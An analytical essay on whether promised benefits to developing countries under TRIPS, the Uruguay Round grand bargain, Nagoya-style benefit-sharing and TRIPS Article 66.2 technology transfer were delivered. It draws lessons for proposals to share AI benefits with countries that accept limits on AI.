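# Promised benefits for developing countries under TRIPS, the Nagoya Protocol and pathogen-sharing rules, and what their record suggests for AI

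## Two kinds of bargain and how to judge them

Since the 1990s, several international agreements have asked developing countries to give something up in return for a promised benefit. These agreements cover patents, plants and other genetic material, and samples of dangerous viruses, and they involve two kinds of bargain.

In one kind of bargain, a country accepts a restriction and other countries promise to compensate it. The main example is TRIPS, the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, which obliges governments to meet common minimum standards for protecting patents and other intellectual property. Developing countries that joined gave up much of their freedom to set weaker rules, and in return expected better access to rich countries' markets and help with technology.

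In the other kind of bargain, a country supplies a resource in return for a promised share of whatever others gain from it. Lawyers call this access and benefit-sharing. The country or community that supplies the resource is the provider, and the company or researcher that works with it is the user. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 applies this arrangement to genetic resources such as plants and microbes, and a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) framework applies it to influenza viruses with pandemic potential.

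This difference affects how to judge results. A country that has tightened its patent law bears the cost every year, whether or not the promised compensation comes. But if a plant sample leads to no product, there is nothing to share, so the provider can receive nothing without anyone having broken a promise.

AI benefit-sharing means deliberate efforts to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems or a share of AI profits. Some proposals would offer it to countries that accept limits on AI. Such a country would take on the limits at once, but the benefits would come later, from the governments and companies that control the most capable systems, and the country might have little means of making them deliver. Negotiators in trade, biodiversity and health have been making promises like this for about thirty years, long enough to check which benefits arrived and use that record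 to judge current promises about AI.

### Patents, the WTO and the WHO

A patent is an exclusive right over an invention, and is itself a bargain. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, the inventor publishes enough technical detail for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. In return, the inventor can stop others from commercially making, using, importing or selling it, generally for 20 years from the filing date, or can license it to them for royalties. The usual justification is that without patents, competitors who had spent nothing on research could copy the result, so inventors would hold back new products or keep them secret.

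Patents are also territorial, so an inventor needs a separate one in each country or region. A country that offers no patents on medicines can therefore let its own factories copy a drug patented elsewhere. TRIPS, an agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), largely removed that option. The WTO, founded in 1995, conducts trade negotiations, lowers trade barriers and settles disputes. It has 166 members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Members can enforce TRIPS through the WTO's dispute process, where a government that fails to protect patents can face a complaint from another member and, eventually, trade retaliation.

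TRIPS requires WTO members to offer patents in all fields of technology, for at least 20 years from filing, whether the owner makes the product locally or imports it. Governments kept some discretion through what are known as the TRIPS flexibilities. The most important is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Members may also refuse patents on plants and animals, but not on micro-organisms. The two bargains can therefore apply to the same product. For example, a company that develops an invention from a soil bacterium can seek a patent on that invention in the country that supplied the bacterium.

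The WHO is the United Nations agency for public health, where member states negotiate over sharing virus samples and the vaccines developed from them. It has no sanction comparable to the WTO's, so a country that breaks a promise on vaccines does not face the same risk as one that breaks a promise on patents.

### Why a promise can lose force after signature

In both bargains, one side delivers before the other. A government rewrites its patent law, or a laboratory ships a sample, early on. The compensation or royalty is due later, sometimes decades later, when the party that owes it already has what it wanted. Economists call this a commitment problem. It can arise without bad faith, because governments change, budgets tighten, and a company that meant to share may come to sincerely believe that the sample contributed very little to the product.

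The Ideas Letter's *The Equity Trap*, an essay by an intellectual property scholar who advised developing countries on a 2023 treaty about life in the high seas, describes why governments and indigenous peoples often settle at the outset for far less than a share of the eventual profits would bring. They expect that once a product earns money, they will have neither the information nor the leverage to enforce the contract. Settling early may be sensible for a provider who doubts the larger sum will ever come, but it also means that a user can honour a contract in full and still deliver little.

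The essay gives two examples, rooibos tea and an Ebola drug. Rooibos comes from a plant of South Africa's Cederberg Mountains, and the San and Khoi peoples hold the traditional knowledge of how to grow and use it. In 2015 a South African government review found a strong case for compensating them, but it took until 2022 for about $800,000 from worldwide sales to reach indigenous communities. The American company Regeneron produced the Ebola drug in 2020 from the genetic sequence of a virus taken from a survivor of the 2014 outbreak in Guinea. A German research centre, the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine, had put the sequence in a public database without restricting its use. According to the essay, Regeneron owes Guinea neither a share of the profits nor affordable doses, on the argument that it used information about the virus and not the virus itself.

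The Ideas Letter treats both the rooibos and Guinea cases as failures of fairness, but the providers had different leverage. Rooibos is very hard to grow anywhere else, so the industry could not easily leave the country whose government was pressing the claim. That may be part of why the San and Khoi received anything. Guinea had nothing left to withhold once the sequence was public. A provider has even more leverage if the user regularly needs fresh material, because it can stop supplying it.

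### Fair and equitable benefit-sharing in international law

Negotiators usually use the phrase "fair and equitable" sharing of benefits. *Fair and Equitable Benefit-Sharing in International Law* (Morgera, 2024) aims to explain what the phrase means across all of international law. Elisa Morgera is an environmental lawyer and a United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and climate change.

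Morgera finds an early root of benefit-sharing in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. The stronger influence was the New International Economic Order, a campaign by newly independent countries in the 1970s to restructure the world economy. The campaign produced the idea that the minerals of the deep seabed are a common heritage, which a few technically advanced states should not be able to take for themselves. Morgera writes that the campaign's larger project ended after the WTO was created, but its call for equity among states survived in environmental law, including the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity and its Nagoya Protocol. The histories of the two bargains are thus connected, because the trade order that brought in TRIPS displaced the campaign from which much of benefit-sharing descends.

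Her account centers on the verb "share", which she reads in the treaties as identifying and dividing the benefits together, in a continuing dialogue that pays particular attention to the vulnerable. A payment set by one side alone does not meet this definition. "Fair" refers to the procedure and "equitable" to the substance of the outcome. She judges deals by two conditions borrowed from the legal theorist Thomas Franck, as interpreted by Roland Kläger. The first is that no party's claim, even one of national sovereignty, may automatically override the others'. The second is that an unequal result is justifiable only if it brings advantages to everyone. Neither condition specifies how much each party should receive, so a contract with a tiny royalty could arguably satisfy the second if it leaves the provider better off than having no contract.

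Monetary benefits are payments such as access fees, milestone payments and royalties. Non-monetary benefits include training, research results, joint work, technology and products such as vaccines. These can usually start sooner and may help a country earn its own money later, but Morgera warns that they can also leave recipients dependent on ready-made solutions that suit the donor's needs better than their own.

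Countries can also organise sharing between them in two ways. Under a bilateral system, such as the Nagoya Protocol's, each provider and user negotiate a contract. Under a multilateral system, common rules set the terms, often with a shared pool that users pay into and beneficiaries draw from. Morgera (2015), in *An International Legal Concept of Fair and Equitable Benefit-sharing*, points out that treaties using the bilateral system leave the terms to parties with very unequal bargaining power, without specific criteria for what the contract should contain or an international body to oversee particular deals. Sharing within a country is a separate matter, because money that reaches a government does not necessarily reach the community whose land or knowledge produced it.

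In discussing indigenous peoples' land, the same paper distinguishes benefit-sharing from compensation. Compensation makes up for losing control of a resource and the income from it. Benefit-sharing is meant to add new income while the community keeps control, or even gains more. By that standard, the legal concept of benefit-sharing is a much better fit for the bargain in which a country supplies a resource than for the TRIPS bargain, in which the country gives up control over its own rules and asks for compensation.

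The concept's legal weight is debatable. Morgera contends that it has become a general principle of international law that can limit states' discretion even where no treaty applies, though she acknowledges that courts and scholars disagree about how such principles arise. Even if she is right, the principle would mostly supply an aim and a procedure, and a country waiting for payment would still need to establish how much it is owed and by whom.

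She writes that in practice benefit-sharing "rarely achieves its stated fairness and equity objectives" and ends up entrenching or worsening unequal relationships. In her 2015 paper she said only that it "may" work against its purposes. The evidence is thinner than the later wording suggests. She calls it fragmented herself, and the work she cites at that point concerns the fairness of nature conservation, which is very different from vaccine or patent agreements. Her judgement is a good reason to examine the individual regimes, but it can't replace examining them.

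### Five questions for every case

The cases differ in subject and in scale, so comparing them takes a common set of questions:

- Was the promise binding?
- Was it quantified, with an amount, a share or a deadline?
- Who had to pay?
- What leverage did the recipients keep after doing their part?
- Who measured delivery?

A promise is binding here if breaking it has a legal consequence, such as a WTO complaint or a lawsuit over a contract, so sympathetic language alone is not enough. An essay in The Ideas Letter counts 27 references to equity or equitable outcomes in the preamble of the Nagoya Protocol and 36 more in its operative provisions, compared with 17 in the whole high-seas treaty. Word counts are weak evidence, and the essay's author worked on the high-seas treaty. But the essay also proposes concrete remedies, specifying in the text the percentage of profits or products that users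 must share and requiring technology transfer in health emergencies.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea promised equitable sharing of the financial benefits of deep-seabed mining but gave no figures, so no recipient could show that a particular sum was overdue. Morgera reports that four decades later the responsible authority was still working out how to divide the money, although it had already arranged training and scientific cooperation.

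Governments sign treaties, but companies own most of the technology and make most of the profits, so the promised benefits would have to come largely from companies. A government's promise that technology will flow abroad means little if the government cannot make its companies share it.

Negotiators tend to leave measurement until last, but without it nobody can tell whether a promise has been broken or is just taking a long time to fulfil. The high-seas treaty provides for a standard identifier that stays with a collected sample and the sequence data derived from it, through databases, publications and patents. Its supporters hope this will make use of the samples and data visible enough to charge for. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a provider depends largely on its contract and the user's reports to find out what became of its sample.

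A treaty can do well on the first two questions and still fail to produce the payments it promised. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, created a shared system for major crops such as rice, potatoes and maize. Its standard contract requires seed companies, in some cases, to pay a percentage of their gross sales. The benefits are meant to go to farmers, above all in developing countries, whether or not their own country contributed any seed, so no single provider can claim payment for itself. Morgera, citing a 2013 volume from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that the payments from sales had not yet materialised and that the treaty's benefit-sharing fund was running on donations.

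## The Uruguay Round: patents in exchange for market access

TRIPS came out of the Uruguay Round, trade negotiations that opened in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986 and ended with a signing in Marrakesh in April 1994. Countries negotiated under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty mostly about tariffs and quotas on goods. The Round extended the trading system to intellectual property and services, and created the World Trade Organization (WTO) to run it.

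Before the Uruguay Round, developing countries had negotiated mainly to get into rich countries' markets without opening their own to the same degree. The exchange that replaced this approach got its usual name, the "grand bargain", from the Canadian economist Sylvia Ostry's *The Uruguay Round North–South Grand Bargain* (2009). Developing countries accepted TRIPS and rules on services, and rich countries agreed to open their markets to textiles, clothing and farm goods. Rich countries had heavily protected these industries, in which many poorer countries could compete.

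*The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) collects the negotiators' own accounts. In it, India's chief negotiator, A.V. Ganesan, describes what his country had to give up. India's 1970 patent law allowed patents only on the processes for making medicines, not on the medicines themselves, and these patents lasted seven years. Anyone could make a patented medicine for a royalty of at most 4 percent. Indian companies copied successful foreign drugs and sold them within three to five years of their launch elsewhere, at a fraction of the world price. By Ganesan's account, industrialised countries owned nearly 99 percent of the world's patents, so developing countries expected to lose from stronger protection and gain nothing.

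Brazil also expected to lose. Its negotiator, Piragibe dos Santos Tarragô, reports an industry estimate that a new patent law would immediately add more than $500 million to the country's import bill. After a change of government in 1990, Brazil began to use its acceptance of drug patents to bargain for better terms in agriculture. That exchange was political, and no clause in TRIPS made a country's patent obligations depend on whether it could export more beef or clothing.

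### The single undertaking

Before the Uruguay Round, a government could reject an agreement it disliked and still benefit from it. The previous round, in the 1970s, produced optional codes on subjects such as customs valuation. A country that signed a code had to apply it in its dealings with every GATT member, including those that had not signed. J. Michael Finger, then the World Bank's lead economist for trade policy, explains this rule in *The WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries* (2000).

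The Uruguay Round ended this choice with the single undertaking, a rule that a government had to accept the whole package, including the patent rules, to get the textile concessions. A government that refused stayed out of the WTO and kept only its rights under the old GATT, which expired at the end of 1995. Finger suggests that rich countries may at first have wanted only about 20 developing countries to accept the new rules, and then realized they could bind all of them. He writes that many of the others gave heavy weight to the diplomatic value of membership and did not examine the obligations carefully.

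They also had few people to do the examining. GATT had 65 developing-country members when the Round began, and Finger counts 20 with no delegation in Geneva and only 12 with a delegation of more than three people. Argentina's negotiator, Antonio Gustavo Trombetta, recalls that 14 developing countries submitted a joint proposal on TRIPS, but only a handful could attend all the small informal meetings where much of the bargaining happened. Finger and Schuler (1999), in *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments*, conclude that these countries felt no ownership of the reforms they had agreed to.

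### When the market access arrived

Since 1974 rich countries had limited textile and clothing imports through the Multifibre Arrangement, a system of country-specific quotas that departed from normal GATT rules. The Round's Agreement on Textiles and Clothing scheduled the end of these quotas in four steps. Importing countries had to bring products making up at least 16 percent of their 1990 import volume under normal rules in January 1995, another 17 percent in January 1998 and another 18 percent in January 2002. They could leave the rest, up to 49 percent, until 1 January 2005.

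Even these shares overstate the early progress. Importing countries chose which products to release from quotas, and they could count goods that had never been under quota. This let them meet much of the early targets while keeping quotas on the clothing that developing countries most wanted to sell. The remaining quotas did grow faster than before. A quota that had been growing by 6 percent a year would grow by about 7 percent a year from 1995, 8.7 percent from 1998 and 11 percent from 2002. By the end of 2004 it would have risen by about 134 percent, compared with 79 percent at the old rate.

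Developing countries had to meet most of their own obligations sooner. They had to apply most of TRIPS by January 2000, and Finger notes that their tariff cuts were also in place by then, while the main concession they had received was still five years off. Countries that had no patents on medicines could wait until 2005 to introduce them, and Tarragô says that negotiators accepted this period as a match for the ten-year periods in textiles and agriculture. But TRIPS required these countries to accept patent applications from 1995, and sometimes to give the applicant exclusive selling rights before deciding on the patent. The selling rights may have mattered less than this suggests, since Ganesan knows of only one application for them in India during the whole period.

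The quotas ended on time, so on textiles developing countries got what rich countries had promised. The promise was binding, with percentages and dates, and rich countries kept it about as late as the text allowed. The benefits were uneven, because the quotas had also reserved part of the market for smaller exporters, who now had to compete with China. Chinese sales rose so quickly that the European Union and the United States negotiated new limits with China in 2005. The EU limits lasted until the end of 2007 and the US limits until the end of 2008.

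In agriculture, rich countries had promised much less. They agreed to convert farm import quotas into tariffs, cut farm tariffs by an average of 36 percent over six years, and reduce their most trade-distorting domestic subsidies by 20 percent. The 36 percent was a simple average across products, with a minimum cut of 15 percent for each. Cutting a 2 percent tariff to 1 percent therefore counted as much as cutting a 200 percent tariff to 100 percent, so a government could make its deep cuts to tariffs that were already low and stay near the minimum on sugar or dairy products.

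In 2000 Finger wrote that the liberalisation of agriculture was "yet to be negotiated". New farm talks began that year and became part of the Doha Round, which governments launched in 2001 and never completed. WTO members agreed to abolish farm export subsidies only in 2015, and large domestic subsidies remain. A government that signed in 1994 hoping to sell much more grain or beef had good reason to be disappointed, but it usually had no grounds for a legal complaint, because the commitments in the text fell well short of that hope.

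### Estimates of the costs and gains

Finger and Nogués, in *The Unbalanced Uruguay Round Outcome*, a World Bank working paper, argue that the exchange was lopsided because lifting a textile quota and passing a patent law have very different economic effects. Trade negotiators treat the two alike, valuing each by how much it will increase a country's imports. A country that removes a trade barrier usually benefits, because its own consumers pay less. When a country that produces few inventions strengthens its patents, its consumers pay more, mostly to foreign companies, and its government has to pay for the new system. On this argument, the bargain could have hurt developing countries even if rich countries had kept all their promises ahead of schedule.

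Finger and Schuler tried to estimate the cost of setting up the new systems from past World Bank projects. Mexico had spent more than $30 million on intellectual property laws and enforcement, and Argentina more than $80 million on plant and animal health. Customs reform had some 16 elements that could each cost over $2.5 million, or $40 million in all. These sums add up to $150 million, which is Finger's figure for what it would cost each least developed country to implement just three of the Round's agreements. That was more than the annual development budget of 8 of the 12 least developed countries for which he and Schuler found budget figures.

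The $150 million estimate is very rough, and only about a fifth of it concerns intellectual property. The projects behind it were in more advanced countries, and the ones on food safety and animal health did not list compliance with WTO rules as an objective. Most poor countries had not spent the money. Finger judged that 80 or 90 of the WTO's 109 developing and transition members were in violation of the three agreements in January 2000, and WTO members have repeatedly extended the TRIPS deadline for the least developed countries. The estimate is better evidence that negotiators agreed to obligations without working out what they would cost than of what poor countries paid.

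The agreements did call on rich members to provide technical assistance, but Finger points out that this was not a binding commitment. Developing countries had accepted duties that another member could enforce in exchange for help that they could only request. (TRIPS also contains a firmer duty, in Article 66.2, to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries.)

Patent payments are a separate and probably larger cost. In *Reaping What You Sow*, McCalman (2001) estimated how much income TRIPS would move between countries by strengthening patents, assuming the amount of innovation stayed the same. The United States was the main beneficiary and developing countries were major contributors, but Canada, Britain and Japan also paid sizable amounts. Higher prices also cause a deadweight loss, which benefits no one, because people forgo purchases they would otherwise have made.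 McCalman found that the increase in this loss could cancel as much as a fifth of the efficiency gains from the Round's trade liberalisation.

A model that holds innovation fixed leaves out the main argument for patents, which is that they encourage innovation. *Who Enjoys TRIPs Abroad?* (McCalman, 2005) uses a later model in which innovation responds to patents. It still finds that most countries make net payments abroad, but that all of them could benefit in the long run. The size of the gain for poorer countries depends on whether their own patent laws increase research. *Trade, Innovation and Optimal Patent Protection* (Hémous, Lepot and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of drug research, which found that stronger patents in developed countries led to more innovation, while stronger patents in developing countries had no significant effect.

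Hémous and his co-authors also built a model of trade and patents that divides the world into twelve parts, and fitted it to data from 1992 and 2015. They infer the strength of each country's patent protection from how often foreign inventors patent there, relative to how much they sell there. They estimate that the expected life of a patent, allowing for the chance that it isn't enforced, rose from about 2.3 to 4.5 years in India and from about 5 to 7 years in China. It was about 13 years in the United States, so if TRIPS was meant to make protection equal, it fell far short.

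Hémous and colleagues then model what would happen if developing countries returned to their 1992 levels of patent protection. Welfare, measured as an equivalent change in consumption, would rise by 0.48 percent in China, 0.20 percent in India and 0.02 percent in Brazil. If tariffs also returned to their 1992 levels, every country would lose, including India by 3.3 percent and Brazil by 1.9 percent. They conclude that WTO membership was beneficial on balance, even for countries that TRIPS harmed.

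That is a good argument for belonging to the WTO, but a weaker one for the grand bargain. The model includes all tariff changes since 1992, whether or not the Round caused them, and some of these were cuts that developing countries made to their own tariffs. The comparison leaves out textile quotas and farm subsidies, which were central to what developing countries had bargained over. Forecasts from the time offer more direct support. According to Hémous and his co-authors, a 1995 review of thirteen studies concluded that the Round's cuts in protection for goods would raise real incomes in developing countries by 1.2 to 2.0 percent. But nobody has since measured the effects of the whole package.

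Supporters of TRIPS can also point to countries that became owners of patents. China's share of international patent applications rose from 0.1 percent in 1992 to 6.3 percent in 2015. But China joined the WTO only in 2001, and Hémous and his co-authors attribute the rise to reforms in its own institutions and policies. India is now a leading supplier of generic medicines, but Ganesan traces that success to the 1970 law, which TRIPS forced India to replace. He also recalls that India initially feared the rules on services more than those on patents, and then built a large software export industry. India's experience suggests that governments were poor at predicting which parts of the package would hurt them.

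Thomas Cottier, who led Switzerland's TRIPS negotiators, takes a more favourable view in a chapter of *Intellectual Property and Global Inequality*, edited by Benoliel, Yu and colleagues (2024). He accepts that the change was costly and at first mainly benefited foreign companies, but argues that secure property rights strengthened the rule of law and encouraged investment. He adds that developing countries other than Brazil, India and China benefited from "benign neglect", because their weak enforcement did too little damage to trade for rich countries to pursue them. This fits the low levels of protection in the 2026 model. It also means some countries avoided much of the cost by not fully doing what they had agreed to do.

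### Section 301 and the dispute over consent

Some scholars dispute that developing countries made this trade freely. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to impose tariffs on a country whose practices it judges unfair, without waiting for an international ruling. From the mid-1980s, the United States used this power against countries that did not protect American patents and copyrights.

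Brazil, which gave no patents on medicines, was an early target of US pressure. KEI's *U.S. Department of State cables regarding Brazil and pharmaceutical patents and prices* summarises diplomatic messages from 1986 and 1987 that the campaign group obtained under freedom of information law. In a survey that US officials had requested, 16 drug companies in Brazil put their losses from copying at $402 million over ten years. Only one counted patents among its main concerns, and most of the others seemed to accept copying as part of doing business there. The drug industry's association in the United States was keener than these companies on a Section 301 trade case. In November 1986 the US ambassador recommended also raising Brazil's patent law in GATT, arguing that multilateral pressure would encourage other countries to look into it.

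In July 1988, four days before a meeting of the Round's main negotiating committee, the United States announced that it would retaliate against Brazil. *U.S. Actions Against Brazil Protested in GATT* (Raghavan, 1988) reports that Brazil's delegate said the country's laws complied with every treaty it had signed, and accused the United States of trying to make Brazil "mould its position in the Uruguay round" to suit a stronger country. The American delegate replied that Brazil was guilty of piracy. Diplomats from developing countries suspected that Washington had published a list of products it might target so that Brazilian exporters would lobby their government to give in.

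That October the United States put 100 percent tariffs on some Brazilian paper products, drugs and consumer electronics, covering about $39 million of trade a year. It lifted them in 1990, after Brazil's new government promised a patent law. The tariffs covered a tiny share of Brazil's exports, but other governments could see that they might be next. Ganesan writes that India faced the threat of American retaliation against its garments, and that this pressure was the main reason it agreed in April 1989 to negotiate on patent standards. An Indian columnist called the day it agreed a "Black Wednesday". In *Brazilian Legend Celso Amorim Recounts Negotiation For TRIPS Flexibilities* (2017), Amorim, a Brazilian diplomat and later foreign minister, told Intellectual Property Watch that Brazil had negotiated "under duress" throughout, with pressures that included threats to its financing from the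 International Monetary Fund.

In their 2002 book *Information Feudalism*, Peter Drahos and John Braithwaite argue that TRIPS was not negotiated fairly. They say a fair negotiation requires that everyone with an important interest is represented, that the parties understand the likely consequences, and that nobody coerces anybody else. The record supports them on each count, at least for the smaller countries. Most of these had almost no staff in Geneva, nobody had estimated what the obligations would cost, and the threats against Brazil and India were explicit.

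There is also evidence that the agreement was a genuine bargain. Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's Brazilian head, wrote in the foreword to Watal and Taubman that rich countries disagreed with each other over much of the text and developing countries made crucial contributions to it. Tarragô and Trombetta both describe how negotiators worked hard, with some success, to keep room for compulsory licences. Governments were also changing their minds for domestic reasons. Brazil and Argentina elected leaders who favoured freer markets, and India had begun to want a larger part in the world economy. Ganesan insists that American pressure was the main reason for India's shift but not the only one.

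I would not treat these accounts as rivals.

Brazil and India agreed by choice, but American threats had made the consequences of refusing worse. By 1989 they were comparing the package with a future in which the United States might tax their exports at any time, rather than with the trading system of 1986.

One of the main gains for developing countries was the WTO's dispute process, under which a government that lost a case could no longer block the ruling, as it could under GATT. Tarragô writes that developing countries agreed to put TRIPS under the new process because they expected it to protect them from unilateral sanctions. Brazil used the process to win a case against American cotton subsidies, and after WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate in 2009, the United States settled with payments to Brazil's cotton growers. But part of the benefit was relief from a threat that the United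 States had itself created, and American trade pressure continued after 1995, including over medicines.

The protection also proved less durable than the patent obligations. In December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. Since then, a losing government has been able to stall a ruling by appealing it. A developing country accused of breaking TRIPS can also do this, but it cannot count on the WTO to stop a larger country from imposing tariffs on it.

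## The duty to transfer technology to the poorest countries

Article 66.2 of TRIPS was a firmer promise than most offers of help that rich countries made in the Uruguay Round. It concerns the least developed countries, a group the United Nations lists as the world's poorest. In 2008 the list had 50 members, 32 of which belonged to the WTO.

Under Article 66.2 of TRIPS, developed countries "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to encourage technology transfer to least developed countries, so that those countries can "create a sound and viable technological base". The word "shall" makes this a duty, and WTO ministers confirmed in 2001 that it is mandatory. But governments only have to offer incentives, such as tax breaks, grants or insurance, not to transfer the technology itself. The companies, universities and research institutes offered these incentives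 are free to ignore them. A government that offers incentives has arguably done its duty even if no technological base results.

The article also leaves open how large the incentives must be, how many countries they must reach and who decides whether they are enough. TRIPS defines neither "technology transfer" nor "developed country", so it isn't clear which governments have the duty. JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021) notes that the duty also has no completion date. Negotiators could have been more specific. The 1992 UN climate convention lists the countries that must help with technology transfer and commits them to finance it as well as promote it, though only "as appropriate".

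TRIPS also has weaker provisions on technology. Under Article 7, protecting intellectual property "should contribute" to innovation and the spread of technology. This objective can guide interpretation but gives no country a specific claim. Article 8.2 recognises that governments may need to act against practices that hinder technology transfer, provided their measures are consistent with the rest of TRIPS. A developing country could rely on it when banning an abusive term in a patent licence, but it doesn't oblige any rich country to act.

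Article 67 obliges developed countries to provide technical and financial cooperation to all developing countries, on request and on agreed terms. This cooperation helps those countries meet their own obligations under TRIPS, for example by drafting laws and training patent officials, whereas Article 66.2 covers what the poorest countries were supposed to get in return.

### The 2003 reporting decision

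For several years developed countries reported almost nothing about Article 66.2. In 1998 Haiti asked other WTO members what they were doing under it, and a few reports followed. In February 2003 the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that monitors the agreement, decided that developed countries must submit a full report every three years and update it in the years between.

Each report must describe the country's incentives, the agency that provides them and the enterprises that can use them. The decision requires only "any information available" on results, including which technology was transferred, to which countries and on what terms, so a government that has not tracked results can leave them out. The Council set no common format, and the countries that must provide the incentives write the reports themselves.

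### Moon's studies of the reports

Suerie Moon's *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (2008) covers every report submitted from 1999 to 2007. The 56 reports came from 21 countries and the European Communities and described 292 separate programmes or policies.

Only five of the 22 reporters had defined technology transfer. Moon used New Zealand's definition, which covers equipment, skills, designs, blueprints and the production links through which people use technology. She applied it generously, counting technical scholarships, venture capital, insurance for technology companies, efforts to match businesses in rich and poor countries, and even support for primary education.

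She found that 90 of the 292 reported programmes, or 31 percent, specifically targeted least developed countries in the WTO. Of those 90, 64 involved technology transfer, so 22 percent of all the reported programmes did what Article 66.2 describes.

Some of the other activities that countries reported had little to do with transferring technology to the poorest countries. Spain reported giving a database of Spanish-language patents to Latin American countries, none of which, according to Moon, was a least developed country. Germany described an investment programme that gave the poorest countries no special advantages. Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs made poor countries better able to use technology from elsewhere.

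The 22 percent figure is a share of reported programmes, not a compliance rate. It ignores their size, so a weekend workshop counts as much as a large investment fund. It also depends on how much irrelevant material governments report. In 2007 the United States began limiting its report to incentives targeting least developed countries, which would raise the share even if it transferred nothing more. The figure may understate what these countries received, since it leaves out programmes open to all developing countries. It may also be too high, since Moon used a broad definition and relied on governments' own reports.

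Moon found little evidence that Article 66.2 caused governments to do anything they would not have done anyway. She could not measure its effect directly, because the reports had no baseline and gave funding figures for only half the programmes, and those figures often covered a whole aid budget. But governments attributed only one particular programme to the article, a Swedish one, and many of the others looked like ordinary development aid. Her update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon, 2011), again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond what governments were already doing.

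Participation was also patchy. Nine of the 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had never reported, although five of the nine were EU members that the EU's own reports might cover. No country reported in all nine years.

### The TRIPS Council in 2025 and 2026

*Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018) examined the reports from 2003 to 2016 and found that WTO members still disagreed about what "transfer of technology" and "incentives" mean. Better reports would not have settled this disagreement. In the same year, the LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed countries at the WTO, asked the Council to discuss what counts as an incentive and to decide that developed countries should report only incentives for technology transfer to the group's members. Moon had identified both problems ten years earlier.

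The latest proposal is more modest. The G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries, has proposed a list of incentives that governments could choose to offer. The list includes tax exemptions for companies that transfer technology, extra points in government tenders for bidders with a transfer plan, and licences for government-funded inventions. *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), from South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, supports the proposal and explains that it would create no new legal obligations.

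The WTO's General Council discussed the list in December 2025 without reaching a decision, and the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, did not agree on it in March 2026 either. The General Council adopted a decision on the technology transfer proposals in July, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). The European Union supported the draft and called it a "useful foundation for continuing work in the TRIPS Council" in its *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026*. That sounds more like an agreement to keep talking than a commitment to provide more incentives.

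The Council held its latest annual review of the reports on 12 and 13 November 2026. The WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) describes a new online search function for the reports, which should make countries easier to compare. The programmes members highlighted included cybersecurity, fish farming and digital health records, as well as workshops on intellectual property. The first three could plausibly build technical skills. The workshops are more doubtful, because they may mainly teach officials to run the patent system that the technology was meant to compensate for. Moon counted such training but noted concerns that it encouraged stricter protection than TRIPS requires.

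At the same meeting, the Council finished reviewing the intellectual property laws of Samoa, which left the list of least developed countries in 2014. Samoa had to answer questions from other members, who could compare its laws with detailed rules in TRIPS. Members have no comparable rules for judging whether Germany or Japan provides enough incentives for technology transfer.

*Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026), another South Centre paper, points out that the Council has also never carried out the broader review of TRIPS that Article 71.1 requires. It argues that the review should measure the agreement's effects on technology transfer, health and innovation in developing countries, and reports that developed countries prefer a narrower review of compliance.

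A least developed country could in principle bring a WTO dispute against a developed country over Article 66.2. None had done so when Moon wrote in 2008, and she thought the article's wording was too vague to predict the outcome. Least developed countries hardly ever bring WTO complaints of any kind, though Bangladesh filed one in 2004 over Indian duties on batteries.

Another route opened in March 2026, when WTO members let a long-standing suspension of "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS expire. *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026), a WTO note reposted by the SUFE Academic Newsletter, explains that a country can bring such a complaint if it has lost a benefit it expected from an agreement, even if nobody has broken a rule. A country might be able to bring one over Article 66.2, but it would have to show how much technology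 it could reasonably have expected. Most developing countries want the suspension back because they fear that richer countries will use these complaints against their health policies.

### Private ownership and the capacity to absorb technology

Developed countries mainly respond to the criticism by saying that private companies own most of the technology, so a government cannot hand it over, and that the poorest countries often lack the engineers, infrastructure and businesses to use it.

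Governments should not be blamed for every transfer that fails to happen, because others own the technology. But Article 66.2 already assumes this, so it is a poor defence against the charge that governments offered too few incentives. They control their own taxes, tenders, export credit and research grants. They can also set conditions on the research they fund, which is how the licences for publicly funded inventions on the G-90 list would work. Some governments already do more than hold workshops. The South Centre found that the reports for 2024 included schemes to co-finance private investment and to build research facilities in least developed countries.

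The argument about capacity is stronger. *Panel Policy Answers Needed to Boost Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Saez, 2008) reports on a Geneva discussion where speakers blamed poor results on weak local capacity, bad reporting, and companies' reluctance to trade with or invest in these countries. If a country has few trained technicians and unreliable electricity, a tax break for a foreign manufacturer may achieve nothing. Ireland's decision to concentrate on basic needs may have been a better use of its money.

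But Article 66.2 was supposed to address weak capacity, since its stated purpose is to help these countries build a technological base. Weak capacity is a reason to pay for training and laboratories, and Moon's definition gave governments full credit for both. The Irish argument would also let donors comply without changing anything, because any aid that makes a country healthier or better educated would count as technology transfer. The poorest countries would then gain nothing from the article beyond what they were already getting.

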